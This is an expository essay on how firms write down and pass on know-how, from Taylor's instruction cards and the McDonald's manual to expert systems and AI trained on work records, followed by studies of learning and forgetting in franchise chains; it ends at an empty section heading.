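# Writing down how a business works: from franchise manuals to AI that learns from records

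## What it means to write down how a business works

Codification means putting knowledge into a lasting form, such as a manual, a rule or a database, that others can use without the person who first held it. Businesses codify their know-how because otherwise only particular employees have it, and those employees leave, retire and can only be in one place at a time. Usually, someone explains in writing how to do the job and others read the explanation. AI models can now also learn from records of work, such as emails, call transcripts and past decisions, so some know-how can be passed on to a new person or machine without anyone having described it. How far this replaces written descriptions depends on what they were for.

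If the founder of a café franchises it, a stranger in another town will pay to open a second café under the same name and run it the same way. He needs the recipes and the opening routine, from when to turn on the oven to how to count the cash drawer. He also needs to know when dough is ready to shape, which the founder judges by touch, and which regulars may drink on credit until payday.

The founder has already written down the recipes for her own staff. Nobody has written out the opening routine, but someone could do it in an afternoon, and a franchise manual consists largely of material that can be recorded this easily. How the dough should feel is harder to write down. The founder can say "soft but not sticky", which is true but of little use to anyone who hasn't handled a lot of dough. Her decisions about credit are also hard to pass on. She could list the customers she gives credit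 to in five minutes, but the list would be useless in another town. The stranger needs to know how she tells who will pay, and if he asked, she would probably offer two or three rules that she herself breaks every week.

Economists have debated a similar café. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) use a café franchise as an example of a firm whose local managers know things headquarters cannot learn, such as the tastes of a neighbourhood. Goldfarb replies in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that the franchise manual already covers many local decisions, while headquarters has a great deal of skill in marketing and supply that has not been written down. Both can be true, because the founder knows dough and suppliers but won't know the stranger's town as he will after a year.

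### Knowing and telling

Articulation means saying in words how one does something. Codification, as *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes it, means representing workers' expertise in forms that a firm can store and make available beyond the original situation. A founder who explains her opening routine over the telephone has articulated it but not codified it; a listener who writes it up codifies it. For a long time firms had little reason to distinguish the two, because most of what they stored had first been put into words. But the paper's description does not require expertise to be put into words at all.

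Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but has not put into words, and perhaps cannot. Economists still dispute how much of it is beyond words and how much is merely expensive to write out. Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, quotes the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who holds that no set of instructions can ever be complete, partly because completing them would cost too much. For example, one can always add a line to the opening routine about a late milk delivery, and then another about a late delivery on a public holiday.

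The slogan for the stronger claim, "we can know more than we can tell," comes from Michael Polanyi's *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, gave examples in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966). People can pick out a familiar face among a million but usually cannot tell how they do it. Cyclists keep their balance without knowing the rule Polanyi gives for it, which is to steer towards the tilt in a curve whose radius is proportional to *v*²/*a*, where *v* is the speed and *a* is the angle of tilt. Learning this rule is not enough to keep someone upright. Polanyi also imagines someone who has never seen a car and learns a driving manual by heart. The manual helps, but the learner becomes a driver only as skill replaces the memorized text.

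In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. In his example, a strong chess player tells a weak one every rule and maxim he can. The weak player can memorise them all and still play stupidly, because he has to see which maxim fits the position and how to apply it. A further maxim about when to apply the others doesn't solve the problem, because he would have to know how to apply that one too, and so on without end.

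Polanyi and Ryle describe different problems, and a firm can have either. Polanyi's expert cannot say everything she knows. Ryle grants that one can always, in principle, state why a skilled person succeeds, but his problem is that a reader can have the statement and still be unable to use it. This applies even to recipes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* points out that following a recipe is itself something people do well or badly and improve at with practice.

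Not all philosophers accept Ryle's division. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out the rival view, that knowing how to swim is knowing that a particular way of swimming is a way to swim. One objection is that a beginner can learn this fact from an instructor who points at a swimmer, and still sink. Some defenders answer that one must hold the fact in a practical form, which Carlotta Pavese compares to a computer program that breaks a task into steps the machine can already execute. Whichever view is right, the comparison is useful to anyone writing a manual, because instructions are complete only relative to what the reader can already do. A baker can follow "Shape the loaves", but someone who used to run a shoe shop would need more detail.

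### Three routes to a newcomer

Of the ways to pass on how a business works, a written description takes the least effort to repeat. Once a founder has written a franchise manual, she can give it to a tenth franchisee without writing any more or being in the room. But franchisees can learn from it only what she managed to put into words, and only if they are equipped to apply it.

She can also let the stranger copy something that works. He might reproduce her café as it stands, down to the order of the shelves, or spend some months beside her as an apprentice. Polanyi thought that even skills nobody can describe can be passed on this way, because the pupil discovers for himself what the teacher could not tell him, though he then cannot tell it either. He cites an experiment in which psychologists showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones, without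 telling them which. The subjects learned from the examples and soon showed signs of expecting the shock when they saw the right syllables, but they could not identify those syllables.

In *Transformative AI and Firms*, Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs retell a well-known business case from a 1991 essay by the management scholar Ikujiro Nonaka. In 1985 engineers at Matsushita Electric were designing a home bread-making machine, but the dough kept baking unevenly. They X-rayed machine-kneaded and hand-kneaded loaves and learned nothing they could use. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer on the team, then apprenticed herself to the head baker of the Osaka International Hotel. After months of watching and practising, she had picked up a particular stretch and twist, and after another year of trials she and the engineers had built that motion into the machine. This is a single success, told to illustrate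 a theory, but it gives a fair idea of the effort involved. Two people spent months on one hand movement before there was anything to articulate.

The persistent weakness of apprenticeship is that it takes up the expert's time, which Ide treats as the bottleneck because an expert can work beside only so many novices. Novices do seem to benefit. Ide cites a study of office closures and returns at a Fortune 500 company, in which younger engineers got more feedback when they sat with experienced colleagues and later wrote better code.

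The newest way to capture how a business works is to train a model on traces, the records that work leaves behind. Chatterji and colleagues explain that older automation reached only the tasks that somebody could spell out in precise steps. Ide and Talamàs (2023) argue in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* that AI escapes this limit because it learns by example, finding patterns that nobody can turn into explicit rules. The result is machine-tacit knowledge, which is what a trained model can do but cannot explain. Like the baker's touch, this knowledge is wordless, but it is trivial to copy. A firm can give a second machine the same skill, without an apprenticeship, by duplicating the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

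For the café, this reverses the order of difficulty. If the founder has kept a ledger of everyone who asked for credit, whom she trusted and who paid, a model could learn some of her judgement from it, including whatever leads her to break her rules. But the model would have gaps, because the ledger cannot show whether the people she refused would have paid, and a few hundred entries include few unusual cases. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list rare situations as a limit on machine learning, along with dexterity and reading faces. What she feels with her fingers in the dough leaves no record unless somebody installs a camera or a probe.

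### Retrieval, prompting and fine-tuning

A language model produces text one fragment at a time by calculating which fragment is likely to come next. Its output depends on its weights and on the text it receives. A firm that wants the output to reflect how it works can therefore change either one.

Prompting changes the text a model reads. Someone writes instructions, the software puts them before each request, and the model answers using both. The model's weights don't change, so when the founder deletes an instruction, its effect disappears. A skill file is a stored prompt containing a written procedure, which an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) reads when a task calls for it.

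The words in a prompt or skill file need not be written by a person. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, 61 professionals worked through simulated tasks, such as negotiating a discount with a customer. A language model then drafted a skill file from their finished work, their written reasoning and their conversations with simulated colleagues. The professionals only reviewed and corrected the draft. They still put some of their reasoning into words, but they had less to articulate than if they had written the file themselves.

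Retrieval also changes the model's input, but software chooses what to add. It first cuts the firm's documents into passages and typically converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When the stranger asks what to do about a failed milk delivery, the software converts his question in the same way, finds the nearest passages and adds them to the input before the model answers. According to *Hivemind* (2026), workplace assistants now query wikis, code, project trackers and communication platforms in this way. Retrieval only helps if someone has mentioned the problem in writing, but they need not have written instructions. An email chain about last March's missing milk may serve as well as a page of the manual.

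Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The firm collects examples that each pair a situation *x* with the expert's response *y*, such as a customer's complaint and the founder's reply. For each example, the training program has the model calculate the probability of her reply given the complaint, then computes a penalty, −log *p*(*y*|*x*), which is large when that probability is small. The penalty is about 2.3 at a probability of 0.1 and about 0.5 at 0.6. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over many examples. Afterwards the model tends to answer new complaints in her manner with no instructions or old emails in its input.

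Fine-tuning is the method that can work without a description of how the business runs. Its examples may consist of words the founder used in doing her job, but she never had to explain how she does it. Somebody must still decide whose replies are worth imitating. Firms can also combine all three methods by giving a fine-tuned model a prompt and letting it look things up.

### Four uses of a written description

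Whether a practice has to be put into words may depend on whether the purpose is to capture it, instruct a machine, teach a person, or hold people to a standard. These purposes are easy to confuse because a café manual may serve all of them at once.

The case for learning from traces is clearest for capture. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) cites work by Cho and colleagues in which language models extracted useful tacit knowledge from expert behaviour and improved its transfer to others. It also notes that such work does not settle what form the extracted knowledge should take. A set of model weights and a page of rules might capture the same credit decisions but be useful for quite different things.

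Instructing a machine is a separate question. A model trained on the founder's ledger can learn to lend as she has lent. But if she decides to stop all credit from January, the ledger contains no examples of the new policy, and she can state it in one sentence in a prompt. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) goes further, arguing that autonomous agents cannot tolerate ambiguous procedures or ask for clarification in conversation, which would make good written instructions more important for machines than for staff. That is too strong for assistants that can ask the user questions, but it fits better when an agent runs overnight with nobody to ask.

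People cannot copy a model's weights, but they may not need written instructions to learn either. *Knowledge Activation* draws on the work of Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger, who found that newcomers become competent through partial, supervised participation in the work, not by reading documents in isolation. Chatterji and colleagues leave open whether AI will make codification more or less valuable. It may lose value because machines can pass skills to one another without it, or gain value because someone has to explain to people what the machines have learned. The stranger could also follow a model's correct advice on giving customers credit for years and never learn to judge a customer himself.

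Holding someone to a standard requires one that both sides can inspect. Ide observes that tacit knowledge can't be verified because it is hard to put into precise words, so contracts for passing it on are incomplete. If the bread in the second town is poor, the founder can complain that the stranger proved the dough for less time than the manual requires, but she will have a harder time complaining that the dough did not feel right. The same difficulty remains when the knowledge is in a model instead of a baker. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect that laws in fields such as finance and health may continue to require decisions that people can audit and contest.

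## Case histories of the older tools: instruction cards, franchise manuals, expert systems and knowledge databases

### Taylor's instruction cards

Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who made time study famous, wanted written instructions partly to hold people to them. In *Shop Management* (1903), he advises managers changing how a unionized shop works to begin with one workman. They should pick a job for which they can give directions so exact that anyone who departs from the directions is plainly disobeying an order. If the man says the job is impossible, someone from management should be ready to do it in front of him in the time allowed.

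The workmen did not write these directions. Taylor or an assistant stood by with a stopwatch, preferably timing a "first-class" man and paying him extra for it, and broke the job into elements that often lasted only a few seconds. For a labourer moving earth, the elements were filling the barrow (*a*), getting ready to wheel it (*b*), wheeling it full for 100 feet (*c*), tipping and turning (*d*), returning 100 feet with it empty (*e*), and dropping it to start shovelling again (*f*). Loosening each cubic yard with a pick took a further time *p*. If a barrow holds *L* cubic feet, a cubic yard fills 27/*L* barrows, so the working time per cubic yard over a distance of *x* feet is

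*p* + (27/*L*) × [*a* + *b* + *d* + *f* + (*x*/100)(*c* + *e*)]

The observer then adds an allowance for rest and unavoidable delays, which took up about 27 percent of the time in Taylor's example. Taylor timed elements rather than whole jobs because two jobs in a trade are seldom identical. An observer who has timed the elements can work out how long a job should take even if nobody has done it yet. Taylor thought fifty or sixty elements would cover many thousands of shovelling jobs.

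All of this depended on the observer noting everything that might matter, which beginners failed to do. Taylor admits that he and his first assistant threw away months of observations, usually because they had not recorded some detail that seemed unimportant. He tells observers to record details such as the diameter and length of bolts and the style of clamps. The time taken to tighten a bolt is of little use if you don't know what size the bolt was. Anyone who trains a model on traces can have the same problem, because logs also leave out details that nobody thought to record.

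Taylor describes an instruction card for overhauling boilers at the Midvale Steel Company, where he was master mechanic. He first asked his assistant to write it, but the assistant had never attempted anything like it and failed. Taylor then chipped, cleaned and overhauled a set of boilers himself, timing each element of the work. He found that the men lost much of their time because they had to work in a cramped position, so he supplied thick pads for their elbows, knees and hips, along with special tools, each stamped with its own number. The finished card ran to several typewritten pages and gave the order of operations, the tool for each and the price the company would pay for it. People laughed at the scheme, but Taylor reports that the average cost of an overhaul fell from sixty-two dollars to eleven.

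The card was not the only cause of that improvement. The men also had pads and better tools, and Taylor now paid them by the piece instead of by the day. The figures also come from Taylor, who made his living from the system. The story does show fairly well how much work went into the description. Taylor had to get inside a boiler to learn how to clean it, because he could not simply ask someone and write down the answer.

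Some of what Taylor wanted to pass on would not fit on a card. A machinist cutting steel has to choose a speed, a feed and a depth of cut, and the best choice depends on twelve variables, such as the hardness of the metal and the shape of the tool. Taylor began experiments on this in 1881, and he and his colleagues continued them for most of the next 22 years. They expressed the laws they found as formulas, but an ordinary mechanic couldn't work from them, which is an example of Ryle's problem. Taylor says that making the laws usable was far harder than finding them. His collaborator Carl Barth did this at Bethlehem Steel in 1900 with a slide rule that any mechanic could set.

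In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), Taylor describes several planners each contributing directions to one instruction card, but concedes that many workmen, left to themselves, would pay little attention to it. He therefore added teachers, called functional foremen, to make sure the men understood and followed the card. He excluded only workers' mental operations from time study, and was unsure even of that exception because he had seen someone time boys solving mathematics problems.

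### The McDonald's manual

Franchises are older than the manuals that now go with them. In the nineteenth century, according to the BBC's *How McDonald's revolutionised business*, you might have bought the exclusive right to sell Singer sewing machines in your area. You could run the shop largely as you liked. A McDonald's franchisee buys a way of running a restaurant, which somebody first had to work out.

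By the time Ray Kroc, who sold milkshake mixers, visited Richard and Maurice McDonald's drive-in in San Bernardino, California, the brothers had cut the menu to nine items and removed every step they could from making them. Kroc opened his own McDonald's near Chicago in 1955 and began franchising the format across the country, but outlets didn't always follow it. The Independent's *Fred Turner* (2013), an obituary of the man who wrote the manual, quotes his recollection of an inspection trip to the West Coast: "McDonald's in California was a zoo." Patties were supposed to come ten to the pound, but the Californian outlets were making anywhere from eight to eleven, and some had ground onion into the meat to make it go further.

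Turner had learned the work on the grill at Kroc's first restaurant, and in 1958 he wrote an operations and training manual. It required staff to cut french fries no thicker than 0.28 inches and to put no more than six patties on the grill at once (*Fred L. Turner dies at 80; former McDonald's chief executive*, Los Angeles Times, 2013). The manual grew from about 75 pages in its first edition to 750 by 1991, no doubt partly because the company had added breakfast and chicken to the menu. It covered cooking times, temperatures, portions and how long cooked food could wait before it was served.

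The company also standardized what staff said and did at the counter. *The Empowerment of Service Workers*, in *MIT Sloan Management Review*, describes employees learning a script for suggesting extra items and a fixed order for filling the tray, with cold drinks before hot ones.

Turner could specify the thickness of a french fry because anyone with a ruler can check it. Deciding when the fries were done was harder. McDonald's tried to fix a temperature and a cooking time, but colder potatoes cooled the oil more. Its researchers eventually found that the fries were at their best when the oil had risen three degrees from its lowest point, whatever the temperature of the potatoes. This rule came from extensive testing rather than from interviewing a gifted fry cook, and it meant that a thermometer reading could stand in for a cook's judgement.

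Once the company had a rule like that, it could build it into the equipment and stop relying on staff to read it. In September 1973 Time reported that lights on the grills showed staff when to turn the hamburgers, and that the fryers adjusted themselves to the moisture in the potatoes. Specially shaped scoops made it nearly impossible to put too many or too few fries in a bag. When a student in a class on servicing water filters at the company's training centre asked how much charcoal to put in, the instructor replied that the bag was already measured and he should use it all. Building rules into the equipment was useful because most of the staff were young and turnover in many outlets averaged 100 percent every six months, so many workers left too soon to get much use from a manual of several hundred pages.

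Franchisees stayed longer and had more to learn. In 1961 Turner set up a school, Hamburger University, in the basement of a restaurant in Elk Grove Village, Illinois. Its first class had 14 graduates, and according to the training association ATD (2011), the American campus later taught about 5,000 students a year. By 1973, according to Time, franchisees and managers had to pass a ten-day course that ranged from scraping a grill to double-entry bookkeeping. Large service chains still train people through a mix of manuals, videos, apps, flip charts and time on the job.

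McDonald's also sent inspectors into the restaurants to check how often staff mopped the floor and whether they sold coffee more than half an hour old. Headquarters estimated how much food each outlet should throw away and wanted an explanation from managers whose figures were consistently off. Turner visited restaurants himself. Klein (2013), in *Late McDonald's CEO Fred Turner*, remembers him pointing out fingerprints on a glass door with some anger, then going through the correct procedure with the franchisee until he was satisfied that it would not happen again. Klein, who worked with Turner and plainly admired him, thinks enforcing the standards mattered more to the company's growth than anything else. That is one colleague's opinion, but it fits Taylor's experience that people don't follow written instructions merely because they have them.

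The course did not prepare every franchisee for what they found. Lee Dunham, a former New York policeman, took on a restaurant in Harlem where teenage gangs rapped chains on the counter. He told Time that he showed the gang leaders his licensed revolver, then bought them hamburgers, talked with them and gave some of them jobs. His restaurant was soon taking in more than twice the national average. It is hard to see how a manual could have included this as an instruction, or what would have happened if other franchisees had followed it.

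Franchisees also knew things that headquarters needed and had not thought to ask about. Lou Groen, a franchisee in Cincinnati, noticed that some customers stayed away on Fridays in Lent, when they did not eat meat, and proposed a fish sandwich. Kroc preferred his own idea, a slice of pineapple with cheese in a bun. They put both on sale one Friday, and Groen's sandwich outsold Kroc's by 350 to 6. A manual passes knowledge from headquarters to franchisees, so McDonald's needed another way to learn what its franchisees knew.

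Writing things down did not guarantee that McDonald's would keep them, either. When the company called Turner out of retirement in 2003 to help improve the food, he thought the Big Mac's sauce had lost its flavour. McDonald's had lost the original recipe, even though a sauce recipe is about the easiest kind of business knowledge to write down. Turner got the recipe back from a supplier in California who had helped to develop it.

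### Mrs. Fields and the daily plan

In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies, an American chain of cookie shops, tried to use computers to give managers instructions that changed from day to day, which a fixed manual could not do, such as how much dough to mix on a wet Tuesday. Debbi Fields had opened the first shop in Palo Alto in 1977. Her husband Randy, who had a background in computing, designed software to help distant managers run their shops as she would have.

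At the start of the day the manager typed in what sort of day it was, such as an ordinary weekday or a holiday. The software looked up sales on similar days, set a target for each hour and adjusted the plan as the day's sales came in. As Brynjolfsson and Hitzig recount, it prescribed when to mix dough, bake and give out free samples, which varieties to push and whether to call in more staff. Fields liked to tell how she had no customers on her first morning and carried a tray of cookies into the street, and the software in effect turned that response into a rule for people who might not have thought of it.

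Fields said the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan." Brynjolfsson and Hitzig take the case as an early demonstration that information technology can move decisions from the shop to headquarters. It does show that, but it is less clear whether the decisions were any better. The quotation comes from an admiring 1987 magazine article by Tom Richman, and the following year the company lost money and closed dozens of shops. Its lenders took control in 1993. Good baking instructions evidently did not keep the company from opening too many shops, and that overexpansion, along with debt, probably had more to do with its troubles than the software did.

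For the software to work, someone first had to work out what a good manager does when sales are slow. Walmart's systems relied less on such descriptions. From 1987 the company linked its stores to headquarters by satellite, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that by 1991 its Retail Link network was generating restocking orders for each store. Headquarters could see what sold in a town without asking the local manager about local tastes.

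### Expert systems and the knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call the Mrs. Fields software an expert system, a term from the AI research of the 1970s and 1980s. An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules and applies the ones that fit each case. A programmer called a knowledge engineer usually wrote the rules after interviewing the specialist and asking her to talk through some cases. He then ran the program on new cases and showed her its mistakes. When a mistake reminded her of a condition she had not mentioned, he added it and they repeated the process.

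A computer could apply a thousand rules in moments, but a knowledge engineer might need months to obtain them. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist who did much to establish the field of expert systems, called knowledge acquisition its bottleneck. The term suggests that the expert already had all the knowledge and the difficulty was getting it out. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, disputed this in *Mind over Machine* (1986), arguing that experts mostly recognize situations and respond to them without using rules. In their view, an expert pressed for rules will go back to the ones she learned as a beginner, and a program built from them will perform like a competent beginner. If they were right, better interviews would not have helped much.

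The best-known commercial expert system did work, though. Digital Equipment Corporation let customers choose the parts of their VAX computers, so someone had to check that each order was complete and decide where everything went in the cabinets. In 1978, John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began building a program to do this, which Digital called XCON. A typical rule was, roughly, to assign a power supply if a cabinet held a module that needed power and had room for a supply but none in place. By the mid-1980s, Digital estimated that XCON was saving it tens of millions of dollars a year.

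Configuring computers suited the method unusually well. Much of the expertise consisted of facts about which parts fitted together, and the engineers who had designed the parts knew those facts. Mistakes were also noticed, because a badly configured computer could not be put together. The Dreyfuses' objection is weaker for a task like this than for diagnosing a patient or judging a borrower.

XCON became hard to maintain. It went into use with roughly 750 rules, and by 1987 it had more than 6,000. Digital kept releasing new products, and about half the rules changed every year. Each change could also affect how other rules behaved, so XCON's maintainers had to understand a growing number of rules they had not written. The program had removed a bottleneck in checking orders, but Digital now needed a permanent staff to keep the rules up to date. This was well worth paying for at a company of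 Digital's size, but a café with two branches could never have supported such a staff.

### Xerox technicians and the Eureka database

Xerox gave its copier technicians detailed repair documents. A technician would read the error code on a broken machine and follow a series of tests that ended, if all went well, at the part to replace. The people who wrote the tests had to foresee the faults. Julian Orr, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, spent time in the 1980s following technicians on their calls and eating with them between jobs. In *Talking about Machines* (1996), he describes how often they met faults the documents did not cover. Copiers aged differently, and customers treated them differently.

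The technicians coped by telling stories. On one difficult call, a technician and the specialist who had come to help him faced a machine whose error codes pointed to the wrong fault. They alternated between running tests and telling stories about machines they had known until they found an explanation that fitted the symptoms. The stories show that technicians could put this knowledge into words. They talked about their work all the time, but mostly to each other and over lunch, and Xerox had never collected what they knew.

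In the 1990s Xerox began to collect some of what its repair technicians knew in a database called Eureka, which it first tried out in France. Technicians wrote short tips about problems and fixes that were missing from the official documents. Experienced colleagues checked each tip before it went out to everyone else under its author's name. The names mattered because technicians cared about their reputation among people who could tell a clever fix from an obvious one. People close to the project put the savings at around $100 million, but that figure depends on an estimate of what repairs would have cost without the tips, which nobody can observe directly.

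Eureka required less work from its contributors than any of the other older tools. A technician only had to write a few lines about a fault he had just fixed, for readers who already knew the machine. Those lines would mean nothing to someone who had never opened a copier, so Eureka helped existing technicians but did little to train new ones. It also depended on people taking the time to write tips and on others taking the time to check them. A tip could record the fix that worked, but it usually left out the hour-long conversation in which two people had ruled out everything else, and a learner might have gained more from that conversation.

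### The baker's twist

Ikuko Tanaka's apprenticeship for Matsushita's bread machine came closer than anything at Xerox or Digital to capturing a skill that the person who had it could not describe. The engineers eventually added ribs inside the container to reproduce the stretch and twist she had learned. Nonaka presents the story as tacit knowledge becoming explicit.

The sociologists Rodrigo Ribeiro and Harry Collins doubted this reading in a 2007 article on the bread machine. They argued that the machine repeats one motion under conditions other people have prepared, and has not taken over the baker's skill. Someone still has to measure the flour, follow the recipe and decide whether the loaf is good enough to eat, and a master baker does many other things that the machine was not designed to do. This is a fair objection to the larger claims people make for the story.

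 Matsushita, however, only wanted a machine that made decent bread at home, and for that one motion was enough.

### The limits of description and of success stories

Taylor had cleaned the boilers, Turner had worked the grill, and Tanaka had kneaded the dough. Each had learned the job recently enough to notice what a newcomer would need, which a master with thirty years' practice may no longer see. Describing a practice is therefore more expensive than it looks, because the firm has to pay someone to learn the work before paying for the writing. Learning from records of the work could save much of that expense. It would help less with obsolescence, since a model trained on last year's VAX orders would have no information about this year's parts until somebody had configured orders that used them.

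Firms have mostly not tried to describe exceptions. Instead, ordinary staff usually handle the routine cases and pass the odd ones up to someone who knows more, an arrangement Chatterji and colleagues call management by exception. They quote Alfred Sloan, the head of General Motors, who said in 1924 that he worked fairly hard, "but on exceptions." A manual can be quite incomplete and still be useful if the reader can tell when a case falls outside it and has somebody to call, though Dunham seems to have had nobody to call about the gangs.

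These histories are weak evidence that written description works well when a firm backs it up with training, inspection and good equipment. We know about the boiler card because Taylor was proud of it, and about Turner's manual because McDonald's became enormous. Other chains surely wrote manuals just as thick and went bankrupt, but their manuals did not get the same attention. We also can't separate the effects of the different measures. McDonald's had the manual, the school, the inspectors, the scoops and a very short menu all at once, and there was no second McDonald's without the manual to compare it with.

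## Statistical studies of chains: how much know-how a manual carries to a new outlet

The outlets of a franchise chain share one manual, so its wording can't explain why one store makes the same pizza for less than another. The lower-cost store may have know-how that the manual leaves out, or it may just have steadier customers or a better oven. Much of the difficulty in these studies is telling these explanations apart.

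### Learning and forgetting in pizza stores

In *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, Darr, Argote and Epple (1995) followed 36 stores of one pizza chain in southwestern Pennsylvania, week by week, for a year and a half. Ten franchisees owned the stores. The researchers examined whether the cost of producing a pizza fell as a store made more pizzas, how long the improvement lasted, and whether one store's experience lowered costs at another.

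The usual tool for this is the learning curve. As Lapré explains, researchers often assume that the logarithm of unit cost falls in a straight line as the logarithm of cumulative output rises. This is the same as writing

*c* = *a* × *Q*⁻ᵇ

where *c* is the cost of the next pizza, *Q* is the number made so far, *a* is the cost of the first one and *b* measures how fast the store learns. If *b* is 0.15, each doubling of *Q* cuts the cost by about 10 percent. A new store doubles its total in its second week, but a store that has been open for two years needs two more years to do so, which is why improvement slows down.

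This formula leaves no room for forgetting because, as López and Suñé point out in *Turnover-induced Forgetting*, cumulative output can never fall. Researchers who want to allow for forgetting replace *Q* with a stock of knowledge, *K*, that can shrink:

*K*ₜ = *λK*ₜ₋₁ + *q*ₜ

Here *q*ₜ is this week's output and *λ* is the share of last week's knowledge that survives. If *λ* is 1, no knowledge is lost and the result is the ordinary learning curve. Suppose *λ* is 0.8 and a store makes 1,000 pizzas a week. Its stock of knowledge is 1,000 after the first week, 1,800 after the second and 2,440 after the third. It levels off at 5,000, when the store loses as much each week as it adds. In a model with forgetting this fast, a store that has been open for ten years therefore has no advantage over one that opened last year. If the store then closes for four weeks, its stock falls to about 2,050, and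 with *b* at 0.15 its first pizzas after reopening cost about 14 percent more than before.

Darr and his colleagues found that costs fell significantly with experience, but that stores rapidly lost what they had learned. Stores also benefited from the experience of other stores with the same owner, but not from that of stores with different owners. All 36 stores operated under the same corporation, so if it had been collecting their lessons and sending them out in writing, each store should have gained something from the experience of all the others. Apparently the lessons were not getting into the manual, or not soon enough to affect costs.

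Some of this know-how would have been easy to write down. Argote describes how, when the pizza chain introduced a deep-dish pizza, the pepperoni slid into the middle as the cheese melted. Someone at one store found that arranging the slices like the spokes of a wheel left them evenly spread after baking. The franchisee's other stores picked up the trick first. It stayed with that owner until a consultant from the corporation saw it, because nobody had a reason to tell the other owners. The trick was not tacit in the sense of being hard to put into words, since one sentence and a sketch would have been enough to explain it.

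Kalnins and Mayer (2004), in *Franchising, ownership, and experience*, expect an owner's experience to produce tacit knowledge that is useful mainly nearby, whereas a franchisor's codified knowledge should also help distant outlets. Distance can't easily explain the Pennsylvania result, though, because the stores that failed to learn from one another were all in the same part of the state. Contact between managers seems a more likely explanation. Less knowledge may also have moved between stores than the figures suggest. If an owner tightened the staff rota at all his stores in the same month, their costs would fall together, which could look as though the stores had learned from each other.

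The finding of rapid forgetting is less secure. When *λ* is low, the estimated stock of knowledge is little more than a weighted average of the last few weeks' output, so anything else that lowers costs during a busy spell can be mistaken for knowledge. Estimates of forgetting in other industries have fallen as researchers obtained better data. The best-known case is the American shipyards that built Liberty ships in the Second World War. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, by kingcnut, quotes a 1990 estimate by Argote and two colleagues that the yards' knowledge decayed by 15 to 25 percent a month, and a later estimate by Peter Thompson of 3 to 6 percent. Thompson's own paper, *How much did the Liberty shipbuilders forget?* (2007), used records from the National Archives and allowed for changes in what the yards were building. It concludes that the rate may well be zero.

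Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, describes a similar correction for airliners by Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski, two of whom had worked as economists at McDonnell Douglas. They knew that increases in production costs had coincided with parts shortages, strikes, and requests from airlines with grounded planes for parts from unfinished ones. Once their model included these disruptions, forgetting explained much less of the cost increases. Professional firms may not forget much either. *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* reports virtually no loss of knowledge in seven years of projects at an architectural engineering firm.

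A pizza store may still lose know-how faster than a firm of architects, because its staff leave sooner. Darr and his colleagues suggested high turnover as a cause but, as López and Suñé note, could not confirm it. López and Suñé found clearer signs of this effect on a line where workers cut salted cod with a mechanical saw. They recorded who worked each of 225 shifts and how long each person had done the job. When the company hired temporary workers for the busy season, the line became less experienced overall and productivity fell. The job took little technical knowledge, but newcomers worked slowly because they were afraid of the blade, so a better manual would probably not have made them much faster.

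### Shops that left their chain

If a manual contained everything a shop needed, an owner who had mastered it could leave the chain and carry on as before. *The Dynamic Value of Hierarchy* (Knott, 2001) tests something close to this by comparing quick-printing shops that left their franchise with shops that stayed. The owners who left had already learned the chain's routines, and they had a strong incentive to run their shops well because they kept whatever the shops earned.

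The printers' performance still declined significantly. Their practices drifted away from the routine, and they failed to adopt innovations. Knott concludes that a franchisor does two continuing jobs, enforcing the routine and revising it as conditions change, and that owners need the enforcement even after they have absorbed the routine. This is more surprising than Turner's trouble with the Californian restaurants. A franchisee who puts onion in the patties has an understandable motive, because he gains by it and the harm falls on the brand. The printers had no franchisor to cheat, and they hurt their own businesses by letting their standards slip.

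But the shops that left were not a random sample. Owners who resent rules are more likely both to leave a franchise and to drop its routines. Others may have left because they expected a few bad years and did not want to pay royalties through them. A shop that leaves can also lose a known name and shared advertising, which could hurt sales even if the owner changed nothing. These explanations weaken the result on performance more than the result on drift, since losing a brand name doesn't by itself make a printer change his procedures.

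Knott's result also helps with a puzzle from *The organizational routines factor market paradox*. Strategy scholars usually say that a firm's routines stay valuable because they are tacit and competitors can't copy them. A franchisor sells its routines to strangers, so they can't be very tacit, yet people still pay for them. If shops decline after leaving the franchise, franchisees may be paying partly for the visits and updates rather than the original instructions.

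*Knowledge Transfer and Isomorphism in Franchise Networks* (Brookes and Altinay, 2016) reports a similar pattern from interviews with 32 franchisees in Turkey, half in food and drink and half in retail. The study classed the support each got from the franchisor as limited, evolving or extensive. None of the 11 with limited support conformed to the franchisor's model, while 20 of the other 21 did. Such a clean split is a little suspicious. The information on both support and conformity comes from the same interviews, and a franchisee who has fallen out with headquarters will probably describe its training unkindly.

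Keeping up the visits is hard for a growing chain. Esade's *Can companies grow too fast?* describes a more recent study by Dimo Ringov and three colleagues, who followed a large American chain for ten years. The chain's area organizations had to open new outlets and monitor existing ones, and the researchers found that the two jobs competed for attention. When the organizations opened outlets quickly, their existing outlets tended to follow the routines less closely, even though they still had their instructions, but experience reduced the problem.

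### Copying a working example

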